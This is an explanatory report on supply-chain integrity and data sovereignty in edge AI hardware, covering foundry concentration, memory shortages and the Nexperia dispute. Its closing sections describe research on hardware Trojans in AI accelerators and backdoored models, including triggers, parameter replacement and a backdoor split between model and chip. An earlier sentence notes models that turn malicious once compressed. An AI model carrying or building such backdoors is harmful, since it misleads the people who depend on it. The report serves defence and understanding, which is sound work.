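# Supply-chain integrity and data sovereignty risks in edge AI hardware

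## What is edge AI hardware, and who handles it before use?

Edge AI means running a trained AI model on or near the device that collects the data, instead of in a distant data centre. Edge AI hardware consists of the chips, circuit boards and finished devices that do this in cameras, vehicles, drones and factory machines. Examples include a doorbell that recognises a face without contacting a server and a machine that spots cracked bottles on a conveyor belt.

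Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists cost, choice of model, fast response, operation without a network connection, and sovereignty as the usual reasons for choosing edge AI. Data sovereignty is the ability of a person, organisation or state to decide which laws and parties govern its data. Digital Watch's *Edge AI advantages and challenges shaping the future of digital systems* adds lower bandwidth use, since the device keeps the raw data and sends only results. But keeping data on a device gives the data's owner control over it only if the owner also controls the device, and many companies handle the hardware before the owner receives it.

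### Inside an AI camera

A town might mount a camera above a road junction to count cars and cyclists and raise an alarm when a person is lying in the road. The company that sells the town the camera makes the housing and writes the application, but buys the electronics that run the AI model from another company. They come as a module, a small board sold as one part that carries the main chip, its memory and its power circuits.

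The main chip is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines a general-purpose processor, memory control, input-output circuits and an accelerator on one piece of silicon. The accelerator, often called a neural processing unit (NPU), is built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and with little power. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and the accelerator does many of these operations at once. Without it, the camera would need far more electricity to keep up with live video.

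All of this needs firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its parts. The camera contains several pieces of firmware, because the image sensor and the network chip may each need their own. In *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper for the chip maker Intel, Areno (2020) warns that devices run much of this firmware without checking that it is authentic.

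Developers train the AI model on large machines and then shrink it to fit the edge device. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how they store each parameter in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32, and remove parameters that add little. Attackers can also exploit this step. Researchers have built models that start behaving maliciously once compressed, so testing only the full-size model would not be enough.

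### From circuit design to working camera

Areno divides the life of a component into seven stages: concept, design, integration, fabrication, testing, provisioning (loading keys and other data) and deployment. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same list and adds an end-of-life stage. The chip, the component that contains it and the whole system each go through this cycle. For the junction camera, these are the SoC, the module and the camera, each with a different set of suppliers.

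**Licensed circuit designs.** The chip company licenses some of the SoC's circuits as finished designs, called IP blocks (for "intellectual property"). It might license a processor core from one firm and a video encoder from another. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists these block vendors among the parties that could subvert a chip, along with integrators, foundries, test houses and device makers. A vendor's engineer could hide an extra function in a block that otherwise meets its specification. The chip company would struggle to find it by testing, since it usually can't test a component with every possible input.

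**Chip design.** The chip company's engineers write code that describes how the whole chip should work. Design software turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The company also adds test structures for checking the finished chip. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes both steps. Besides the engineers, the firms that sell the design software and its plug-ins have access at this stage, as does anyone who breaks into the design network. Areno describes how a compromised design tool could insert a circuit that the engineers did not design, or send the design files to an outside server.

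**Layout.** A netlist doesn't include the gates' positions, so engineers at the chip company, or at a firm that sells design services, use software to place the gates and draw the wires. They mostly use standard cells, which are small, ready-made circuits for building digital chips. The result is the layout, the geometric file that a foundry uses to make the chip. Anyone who can edit that file can add or reroute circuits after the design team has finished its own checks.

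**Foundry.** Most chip companies own no factory and send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Few foundries can make the most advanced chips, which is a separate problem. The foundry's staff need the complete layout to make the chip. According to Raj and colleagues, they could use it to recover the netlist, copy the design, produce unauthorized extra chips to sell, or add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. Companies usually cannot patch a hardware vulnerability once the chip has been made, according to *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024).

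**Packaging and test.** Other firms cut up the silicon, seal each piece in a package with electrical contacts, and test it. Rekhi and colleagues hold that a malicious circuit can enter the chip itself only before packaging, which makes testing critical. A dishonest tester could falsify results and let an altered chip through. Around the same time, staff load secret keys and identity numbers into each chip and set its electronic fuses, one-way switches that close off functions such as factory test access. An insider who loads weak keys or leaves a fuse in the wrong state makes the chip insecure, even though its circuits match the design. An insider can also copy the keys without changing the chip.

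**Module assembly.** The module maker mounts the SoC, memory and power circuits on a board. Its staff or suppliers could substitute a worn or counterfeit part, or add a component that looks and works like the genuine one but also does something else. The packaging deadline doesn't prevent this, because it applies to circuits inside the chip, not to other parts on the board. Areno notes that an added component may be detectable once the board has power, for example because it draws unusual current, but that workers who check boards only by eye can easily miss it.

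**Firmware signing.** In the junction camera, the chip company supplies the first start-up code, the module maker adds software for the board, and the camera company adds the application and the AI model. A company then signs the firmware by using a secret key to produce a signature that the device can check with the matching public key. In secure boot, each stage of start-up makes this check on the next stage before running it. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key approved the firmware, but the holder may be a thief who stole the key, or a developer may have slipped in a change before signing. Firmware signing gives a few people power over every camera of the same type, whereas a worker who tampers with boards must handle them one at a time.

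**Distribution.** Products from Axis Communications, a network camera maker, go from a manufacturing partner to the company's own configuration and logistics centre, then to a distributor, a system integrator and finally the customer. Every handover gives someone unsupervised access to the device. Axis identifies altered firmware or settings as a shipping risk and counters it with signed firmware, secure boot and a reset to factory defaults. These measures address software, and a reset would not remove a part that someone had soldered to the board in transit.

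**Installation.** The installer sets the passwords, connects the camera to the town's network and chooses where the video goes. The same person could keep a private account or leave a default password in place, and neither would take more than ordinary technical skill.

The camera company can still reach the device after installation. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), another NIST publication, treats a remote cloud service as part of the product if the device stops functioning without it. (IoT, the internet of things, means connected equipment that senses or acts on the physical world.) NIST's *Considerations for Managing IoT Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (2019) says that such services may have access to some or all of a device's data, or even control the device, and that sometimes only the manufacturer has the authority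 to maintain it. Whoever runs the update service can replace the camera's software years after the factory checks. When the town discards the camera, a recycler can harvest its chips and sell them as new, and they can end up in someone else's module.

The town has a contract with only one or two of these parties. Even organisations that pay attention to their supply chains see little of the rest. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the firm Plexal and GCSCC, an Oxford University cybersecurity centre, found that 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Its survey had just 18 respondents, so the figure is indicative at best.

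### Four kinds of harm

Public debate about "untrusted hardware" tends to conflate four problems: altered behaviour, leaked data, loss of supply, and control by a foreign company or state. The camera can have any one of these problems without the other three.

An employee of a domestic contractor could tamper with the AI model during compression, leaving the camera unable to recognise a person lying in the road. This would alter the camera's behaviour without sending pictures off the device, affecting the stock of replacement cameras or involving a foreign party. Smith and Ingram mention that an attacker might also aim to slow an AI system down or flood its operators with false alarms. These attacks could be as damaging to the town as a missed accident, because staff soon ignore constant alarms.

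Data can leak from a camera that works as intended. An installer who kept a private account can log in and copy the footage while the camera still counts vehicles correctly and raises alarms when it should. NIST describes the opposite case, a device that protects a facility from damage, where an attacker may gain nothing by reading the data but could cause an incident by altering it. Reading a street camera's data is harmful in itself, and the victims include passers-by, whom Fagan and colleagues count among the people a product affects even though they neither bought it nor chose to use it.

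Supply can fail without an attacker. If a fire closes the only factory that makes the module's power chip, the installed cameras still work correctly and keep their data private, but the town cannot replace one that is damaged. Rekhi and colleagues also list uncertain availability separately from Trojans, counterfeits and design theft.

Foreign control differs from the other harms because it is a standing power that may never be used. Suppose a foreign company holds the signing key for a town's cameras and runs their update service, and its government can compel it to cooperate. Even if the cameras work perfectly for fifteen years, with no leaks or shortages, the town has lost some control over them to people it cannot vote out or sue. Foreign control gets confused with the other harms because a party that has it could cause any of them, by ordering a malicious update, demanding footage or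 stopping deliveries. The place of manufacture does not settle who has control. A camera assembled abroad may accept only firmware signed by a domestic company, while one sold under a domestic brand may depend on a key held overseas.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Inspecting the SoC under a microscope can help detect tampering, but it doesn't provide a second source for the power chip. Buying from two suppliers helps with shortages, but it also doubles the number of firms that could leak data or tamper with a part.

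### How edge devices differ from data-centre machines

A data-centre server also contains licensed circuit designs and chips made by a foundry. The junction camera differs mostly in what happens to it later and in how much checking its price and location allow.

Edge AI hardware is often installed where strangers can reach it. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) contrasts cloud servers in hardened buildings with devices in factories, public spaces and remote sites, where an attacker with physical access may be able to extract keys or load malicious firmware. Axis Communications' *Cybersecurity Q&As* also lists cruder attacks: stealing exposed equipment, disconnecting it, pointing it elsewhere or cutting its cables. A camera that left the factory intact may therefore be damaged or tampered with later, so a check at delivery becomes less reliable over time.

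Edge AI hardware stays in place for a long time. Fagan and colleagues write that customers often expect connected products to last for decades. Manufacturers may have planned for only a few years. NIST notes that support can end against a manufacturer's wishes when the supplier of one component stops issuing patches. Plexal and GCSCC found unsupported devices still operating in critical systems.

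Edge devices can be hard to update even while they are still supported. Some are offline for long periods, and some never connect. Microsoft warns that live attack detection, new security policies and revocation (the withdrawal of trust from a key or piece of software) cannot be relied on for a disconnected device. If someone steals the module maker's signing key, a connected camera can be updated to reject it within hours, but a disconnected camera will keep accepting it until a technician arrives. Prompt patching can also be unwise, because a failed update to a device that moves machinery could endanger people. NIST considers it reasonable for an organisation to leave certain devices unpatched and restrict access to them instead.

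Edge devices also often have strict cost limits. A town may own cameras, traffic sensors and parking meters from a dozen vendors, each with its own firmware and update method. Many are what NIST calls black boxes, which provide little information about their components or the outside services they contact, and owners cannot inspect the inside of some at all. A laboratory examination of forty cheap cameras could cost more than the cameras, whereas a data-centre operator can spread the cost of an examination over thousands of identical, expensive servers.

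NIST says a device with fewer functions can pose less risk than a full computer, and a camera that stores no video has no recordings to lose if it is stolen. But edge AI also gives customers more responsibility, which small buyers, such as the town roads department that buys the junction camera, may not expect. Microsoft says cloud customers rely on other companies to vouch for the hardware and the platform, while edge AI customers must do much of that work themselves.

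## How dependent is edge AI on a few factories and component makers?

Edge AI depends on a small number of companies for more than the main chip. A product also needs memory, which comes mostly from three manufacturers, and dozens of small parts that each cost a few cents or less. In 2025 and 2026, shortages of memory and small parts led companies to withdraw edge AI modules and stop car production lines, while the foundries that make AI chips kept running.

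### Foundry market shares

Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts the combined share of the ten largest foundries at 96.5%.

Counterpoint Research, using its own definition of the market, put TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to take 44% in 2026 of a much broader market that IDC calls Foundry 2.0, which also includes packaging, testing and companies that manufacture their own designs.

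Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. It runs from almost 0, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For TrendForce's ten companies, with the smaller shares worked out from their revenue, the sum is:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + 2.3² + (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 5,354

Foundries outside the top ten would add at most about 3 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. TSMC alone accounts for 5,256 points, so the index mostly reflects TSMC's size. A merger between Samsung's foundry business and SMIC would raise it by only 64 points.

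These shares are of revenue, much of which comes from chips for data centres and phones. TrendForce attributes TSMC's growth mainly to AI processors for servers, and partly to new iPhones. In *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the newest manufacturing processes, those of 7 nanometres (nm) and below, brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. A wafer is the thin disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many chips at once, and one made with the newest process costs several times as much as one made with an older process.

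A foundry's share of total revenue can overstate how much edge AI depends on it. Suppose foundries A and B each sell 1,000 wafers of edge chips at $5,000 a wafer, and A also sells 1,000 wafers of data-centre chips at $20,000 a wafer. A then has 83% of the revenue but makes only half of the edge chips. If A raised its data-centre prices, its revenue share would rise further with no change for edge customers.

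### Who makes the edge chips?

The chips themselves give a better measure of edge AI's dependence. The table lists eight well-known ones, with the foundry and process node generally reported for each. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Designers often publish the node without naming the foundry, so the foundry column is less certain than the rest.

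| Chip or module | Designer | Designer's country | Foundry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | NVIDIA | United States | Samsung | 8 nm |
| Jetson Thor | NVIDIA | United States | TSMC | 4 nm |
| Hailo-8 | Hailo | Israel | TSMC | 16 nm |
| CV3-AD685 | Ambarella | United States | Samsung | 5 nm |
| QCS6490 | Qualcomm | United States | TSMC | 6 nm |
| RK3588 | Rockchip | China | Samsung | 8 nm |
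| Journey 5 | Horizon Robotics | China | TSMC | 16 nm |
| Metis | Axelera AI | Netherlands | TSMC | 12 nm |

TSMC makes five of the eight chips, and Samsung makes the other three despite having only 5.9% of foundry revenue. This count covers only eight prominent chips and ignores how many of each the designers sell. Still, it suggests that the revenue figures greatly understate how much edge AI depends on Samsung.

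A chip designer's nationality is a poor guide to where the chip is made. The Jetson Orin, from an American designer, and the RK3588, from a Chinese one, are both made on Samsung's 8 nm process. A town that bought some cameras with each chip would still depend on Samsung for both, and would learn this only by tracing each product's suppliers. Chinese designers are also exposed to other countries' export controls, since Horizon Robotics relies on a Taiwanese foundry that has to follow them.

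Designers have more choice of foundry at older nodes. For example, GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and SMIC both make chips in the 12 to 14 nm range. But a layout drawn for one foundry's process does not work at another, because the standard cells and design rules differ. To switch to GlobalFoundries, Hailo would have to redo the layout, order new masks (the patterned plates used to print the circuits) and test everything again, which could easily take a year or more.

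Designers who use an older node also avoid competing directly with data-centre chips for manufacturing capacity. TrendForce reports that AI server chips kept TSMC's 3 nm and 4/5 nm lines fully booked. Jetson Thor depends on one of those lines, but Metis avoids them by using an older node.

The AI boom still affects older processes. Servers need power-management chips, which foundries make on older nodes, and TrendForce lists demand for them among the causes of growth. Zeng reports that TSMC and Samsung are cutting production on 8-inch wafers, a smaller and older size, and Counterpoint Research says that overseas orders are moving to SMIC, a Chinese foundry. A company that can't get older chips made in Taiwan may therefore come to depend on a Chinese foundry, which would reduce its risk of a shortage but add a risk of foreign control.

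### The memory shortage and the Jetson withdrawals

A device holds its AI model and the images it is processing in DRAM, a type of memory. Many edge products from the late 2010s and early 2020s use LPDDR4, a low-power version of DRAM. They include older versions of NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of modules for robots, drones, cameras and industrial machines.

On 30 April 2026, Connect Tech, a Canadian company that builds boards and computers around NVIDIA's Jetson modules, issued a notice that NVIDIA was discontinuing several of the modules early. According to the notice, *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116*, NVIDIA made the decision because LPDDR4 memory had become scarce and expensive. The affected modules were the TX2 NX, all versions of the TX2i, the 32 GB and Industrial versions of the AGX Xavier, and the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the Xavier NX.

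According to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices*, Connect Tech would accept final orders until 1 July 2026, about two months after the notice, and customers could not cancel or return anything they ordered. Older orders also became binding on 15 July, and the last shipments are due on 15 July 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due to memory shortages* notes that these dates come from Connect Tech, which says it based them on NVIDIA's, so other sellers' deadlines may differ.

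The AGX Xavier Industrial's availability was shortened the most, by four years. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* listed it as available until July 2031, while Connect Tech's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* now lists July 2027. The other modules lost between six and nine months. The longer cut affects industrial customers, who are the most likely to have chosen a module for its long availability.

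NVIDIA followed its notice policy, which commits it to announcing the end of a product at least eight months before the last shipment. Customers here had more than fourteen months. But the policy doesn't cover the date of the last order. A camera company would have had two months to estimate how many modules it would need for production and repairs over the rest of the product's life and would then have had to buy them, with no option to return any surplus.

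The alternative is to migrate to a newer module, and the cost depends on the product. Tom's Hardware describes the Orin NX as close to a drop-in replacement for the Xavier NX, unless the product uses unusual input and output connections. The AGX Orin has the same 699-pin connector as the AGX Xavier, but engineers still need to check its power supply and cooling. The TX2i is harder to replace because neither Orin format has its 400-pin connector, so the company needs a new carrier board, the larger board that the module plugs into. In every case, the company also has to convert its AI model for the new accelerator and test the product again. If the product is a medical device or a machine that can hurt someone, it may also need new safety approval. For a small company, this work could easily cost more than the modules.

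The withdrawals also affect other companies' products. Connect Tech's *CTI Product EOL Notice* (2026) set 1 July 2026 as the last order date for its finished computers based on the Xavier NX. Connect Tech will sell some of the matching carrier boards until the end of 2027, well after its last order date for the modules that plug into them.

Tom's Hardware attributes the memory shortage to manufacturers moving capacity from older types of memory to more profitable ones, especially DDR5 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside data-centre AI processors. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *When DRAM Becomes the Bottleneck (Again)* cites a statement by the memory maker Micron, a member of the alliance, that HBM displaces DDR5 at a ratio of three to one. At that ratio, making one gigabit of HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory by about three gigabits.

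Memory prices have risen sharply as a result. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although suppliers shipped only about 4% more memory. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached a record $27.50 in October. Suppliers expect the market to remain tight into 2028 or later.

Edge AI companies are badly placed in this market. The alliance notes that they often solder memory to the board, so they cannot switch parts without changing the hardware. Large electronics companies have been stockpiling memory, which leaves smaller buyers with last-minute substitutes or whatever they can find from dealers. Counterfeits tend to turn up at such dealers.

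The memory shortage also affects newer modules. Orin and Thor use LPDDR5, which has become more expensive but is still available, according to Tom's Hardware. Raspberry Pi, whose small computers many developers use for edge prototypes, raised its prices by up to 23% in October, its third increase of the year. Liu (2026), in *Memory shortages drive Raspberry Pi prices up by up to 23%*, links the increase to the cost of both LPDDR4 and LPDDR5. Connect Tech lists most Orin modules as available until January 2032 and the Thor modules until 2035 or 2036. These dates are useful for planning, but the AGX Xavier Industrial, which had a similar date, shows that they are not guaranteed.

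Memory is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Samsung, the largest producer, has 38% of DRAM revenue, about half of TSMC's share of the foundry market. But having three large suppliers did not help Jetson customers, because all three had the same reason to move away from LPDDR4.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes transistors, diodes and simple logic chips. These parts switch currents and protect circuits in almost all electronics, including AI cameras. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) says it ships more than 110 billion products a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $2.04 billion, which works out to less than two cents per part.

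Nexperia makes wafers in Europe and sends them to China for cutting and packaging, according to Just Auto. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government, worried that operations and intellectual property were moving to China, used an emergency law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. A week later a special chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. The court put an independent administrator in charge of almost all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia.

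China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car factories soon ran short of chips. Honda shut its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and halved production in Canada, according to Transport Topics. The next day, the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to stop production within days. DIGITIMES reports that the parts maker Bosch put staff on leave or changed their hours at three plants, affecting about 2,500 of the 3,300 workers at its plant in Braga, Portugal.

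On 7 November Honda cut its forecast of annual operating profit from ¥700 billion to ¥550 billion. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes the cut to the chip shortage and to falling demand in Asia, so Nexperia can't account for the whole ¥150 billion.

The acute phase was short. China relaxed the ban after the US and Chinese presidents met in late October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in force, according to a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025).

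By then Nexperia had split in practice. The Dutch head office accused its Chinese units of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and ignoring instructions. The Chinese side complained that the head office had cut off its wafers. In mid-November 2025 Nexperia denied having stopped wafer shipments altogether and said it was also selling wafers directly to customers, who then had to find someone to package them. By August 2026 Wingtech was reporting that the supply of wafers had stopped and that its half-year revenue had fallen by 94%, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

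Shortages continued into 2026, although their cause is less certain. Honda kept three car plants in China closed until 19 January because of a chip shortage. The Star's *Honda extends China plants suspension on chip shortage* (2026) links the shortage to late deliveries from Nexperia, but notes that Honda did not make that link.

The dispute has moved to the courts of both countries. Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, seeking CNY 8 billion (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The court froze CNY 2.1 billion of assets in August. Li's (2026) *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* reports that Nexperia is demanding $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in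 China.

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also let its appointed officials look for new investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025.

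The stoppages on record were at carmakers and their suppliers, not at makers of AI cameras, but cameras need the same kinds of parts. A missing two-cent transistor can hold up a board just as a missing AI chip can. Nexperia had only 9.8% of the markets in which it competes, which would add just 96 points to a concentration index, so market share would not have revealed the danger. Carmakers still depended on it heavily because they approve specific parts for each design and need time to test substitutes.

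### Would factories outside Taiwan help?

A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's advanced chip production, so several governments have subsidised factories elsewhere. TSMC began making 4 nm chips in Arizona and 12 to 28 nm chips in Kumamoto, Japan, around the end of 2024. It also broke ground that year on a plant in Dresden, Germany, for similar older nodes.

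For edge AI, the plants in Japan and Germany may matter more than the one in Arizona, since Hailo-8, Journey 5 and Metis all use 12 or 16 nm nodes. Moving a chip between two TSMC plants would also take far less redesign than changing foundries, but the customer would still depend on TSMC. TSMC could move half its production abroad without changing the concentration index, because the index is calculated by company, regardless of where the factories are.

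Rival foundries would reduce that dependence, and they have made some progress. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. Zeng notes that Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, whose cars run AI models on board. But Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung's share fell from 10% to 6% in just over two years, and says the company still needs to improve its 2 nm yield, the proportion of chips that work. These 2 nm factories are also of little use to a designer who needs 16 nm chips.

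New foundries would not have prevented either of the shortages described above. Nexperia already made its wafers in Europe, but supply broke down at packaging. Much of the new investment in packaging goes into advanced methods for data-centre processors, while most edge chips and simple transistors use ordinary packages from plants concentrated in Asia. Logic foundries don't make LPDDR4, and a company that built a new memory factory would have a strong incentive to make more profitable types of memory.

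Replacing lost packaging capacity also takes time. Honda closed a plant within weeks of the export ban, but in November 2025 Nexperia expected to expand its other sites in stages during 2026. A year later it was still adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and with outside manufacturers.

Buyers can cover some of that gap by stockpiling parts, but the cost varies widely by part. A company that makes 10,000 cameras a year, each with 100 two-cent parts, could stock a year's supply for about $20,000. If each camera also needs 4 GB of memory, a year's supply of memory would cost about $1.1 million at October's price for DDR4 chips. For memory, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance instead recommends designing boards that accept chips of several sizes or from several makers, and writing software that can switch off some features to run with less memory.

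## Can a chip be altered during design or manufacture?

A stockpile protects a camera company against a shortage but not against chips that were altered before they left the factory, because every spare would have the same flaw. Researchers have hidden working malicious circuits in a manufactured test chip and in a commercial AI accelerator, which shows that such alterations are possible. It is less clear who could do this outside a laboratory, and whether the buyer would notice.

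### How a hardware Trojan works

Most hardware Trojans consist of a trigger circuit, which detects a particular condition, and a payload circuit, which does the damage once the trigger fires. The chip works normally until then. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of damage: leaking information, changing the chip's internal state and making the system unusable.

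Attackers therefore choose a condition that almost never arises in ordinary use or testing. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes two common designs. A combinational trigger fires when several signals have certain values at once. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events, for example when a counter reaches a set number. In the junction camera, a combinational trigger might respond to a certain pixel pattern, and a sequential trigger might respond to the ten-millionth video frame.

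Ordinary tests are poor at finding such triggers. Suppose a trigger fires the Trojan when 32 signals match a fixed pattern. The attacker knows the pattern and needs to supply it only once, but testers who feed the chip random values have a 1 in 2³² chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of matching it on each test. At a million tests a second, they would need a little over an hour on average. With 64 signals, the average rises to about 585,000 years.

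A trigger that checks more signals needs more gates, which take up space and draw power. According to Trippel and colleagues, an ideal trigger is small, hard to fire by accident and easy for the attacker to fire on purpose. In 2019 they considered the processor Trojan A2 to be the stealthiest and most controllable foundry attack yet demonstrated. Its trigger is a small analogue circuit, which an attacker can set off by running a program with no special privileges.

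An attacker who has only the finished layout must also find room for the Trojan. Making the chip larger would alert the customer, and moving existing circuits could upset their timing or delay delivery, so the Trojan has to fit in the gaps between cells. Designers can fill some of these gaps, but this is only a partial defence. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts of three circuits, which they had protected with published methods. Some methods did not help, and even the effective ones left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

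### Who could insert one?

The supplier of a licensed circuit is particularly well placed to tamper with it, because the supplier designs the circuit and the customer has no clean version to compare it with. *SENTAUR* (2024) links this risk to deadlines and limited resources, which lead SoC designers to buy circuits and design tools from vendors around the world. A compromised design tool could affect even more products, since many companies use the same few programs.

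An attacker could also alter the layout after the designer sends it to the foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider an attacker who intercepts the file, breaks into the foundry's file storage, or works there and can open the file. The attacker could replace one standard cell with another from the same library, and normal production would carry the change onto the chip. Some cells with opposite functions look alike even in electron-microscope images, and the researchers used such pairs to design a Trojan that gives an attacker extra privileges on the small Ibex processor.

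A foundry could tamper with a chip before its customer starts designing it. Foundries often supply the standard cells that their customers use. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) models a foundry that hides an inactive Trojan in one of these cells. The design team uses the foundry's data to predict the chip's area, power and speed, so its predictions already allow for the extra circuitry. During manufacture, the foundry swaps in an active version of the cell. In simulations of three circuits, the resulting differences in power were within normal manufacturing variation. Engineers often look for Trojans by comparing a chip with a golden reference, a chip or measurement that they trust to be correct, but this doesn't work well if the reference is based on data from the attacker.

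### Why would an attacker choose an AI accelerator?

Errors caused by an altered chip are harder to recognise in an AI system than in encryption, because people expect an AI model to make some mistakes. If an encryption chip computes the wrong result, the recipient cannot read the message and someone investigates. In *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023), a model misread about 1 in 18 traffic signs even on an unaltered accelerator. If the junction camera misses a person lying in the road, the town's staff will probably blame the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an investigator would then have to rule out an ordinary fault, which is much harder than spotting an obvious break-in.

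Security checks also tend to cover only the model, not the chip. A signature on the model file stays valid even if the chip changes the model's parameters after loading them. Programs that scan models for hidden behaviour miss the change because they examine the unaltered file.

But an accelerator's arithmetic has a correct result even when the model's conclusion is wrong, so engineers can check it by running the same compressed model in ordinary software and comparing the two sets of outputs number by number. A mismatch would point to a problem in the hardware or its tools, however accurate the model is. A Trojan can hide among the model's errors only if nobody makes this comparison or the trigger doesn't fire during it.

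### Replacing parameters inside the accelerator

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain mark. An attacker needs to know the model to design one, which makes it hard to build a backdoor into a chip, because companies usually design and make the accelerator before the customer has trained the model. Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem with a Trojan that stays inactive until someone loads it with data for a specific model.

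Researchers added a circuit to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It reads the model's parameters from memory in small batches, and the added circuit replaced a few of them as they arrived, without changing the model file.

The researchers wanted the model to read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a square patch covered 6.25% of the image. A copy of the model and 30 photos of stop signs from their own city were enough, so they did not need the original training data.

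The attack worked on 78.15% of the marked images with 30 parameters replaced, and replacing more raised this to at most about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at around 94%, the same as without the Trojan. The extra circuitry came to 0.24% of the accelerator and did not slow it down. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the model, but that percentage fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters, while the whole network has millions.

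The experiment did not include the hidden channel that the Trojan would need to receive its data in a finished product. The researchers instead loaded the data by reconfiguring the FPGA, which is impossible with an ordinary chip, so the 0.24% does not include a circuit for that channel. They argue that the attack would also work on ordinary chips such as Google's AI processors, but they did not build one.

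Warnecke and colleagues also argue that detection is hardly possible, but they did not test this claim. In their scenario the designer or supplier is the attacker, so no clean accelerator exists for comparison, and reverse-engineering a chip takes rare skills and a lot of money. They accept that comparing many outputs with those of a software version could reveal wrong predictions. This check might work better than they suggest, because the replaced parameters take part in the calculation for every image. The model's raw scores could therefore differ from the software's even when an image contains no patch. They report no such test, and it would find no difference before the attacker loads the data.

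### Dividing a backdoor between the model and the chip

Amgain and colleagues reduced the chip's role in the attack by building most of it into the model. They altered a few parameters so that either one or three of the model's neurons, its basic computing units, respond unusually strongly to a square of 3 by 3 pixels. One circuit added to the accelerator monitors those neurons, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer when they respond. The model still classifies images containing the square correctly on unaltered hardware, so testing the model alone reveals no wrong answers.

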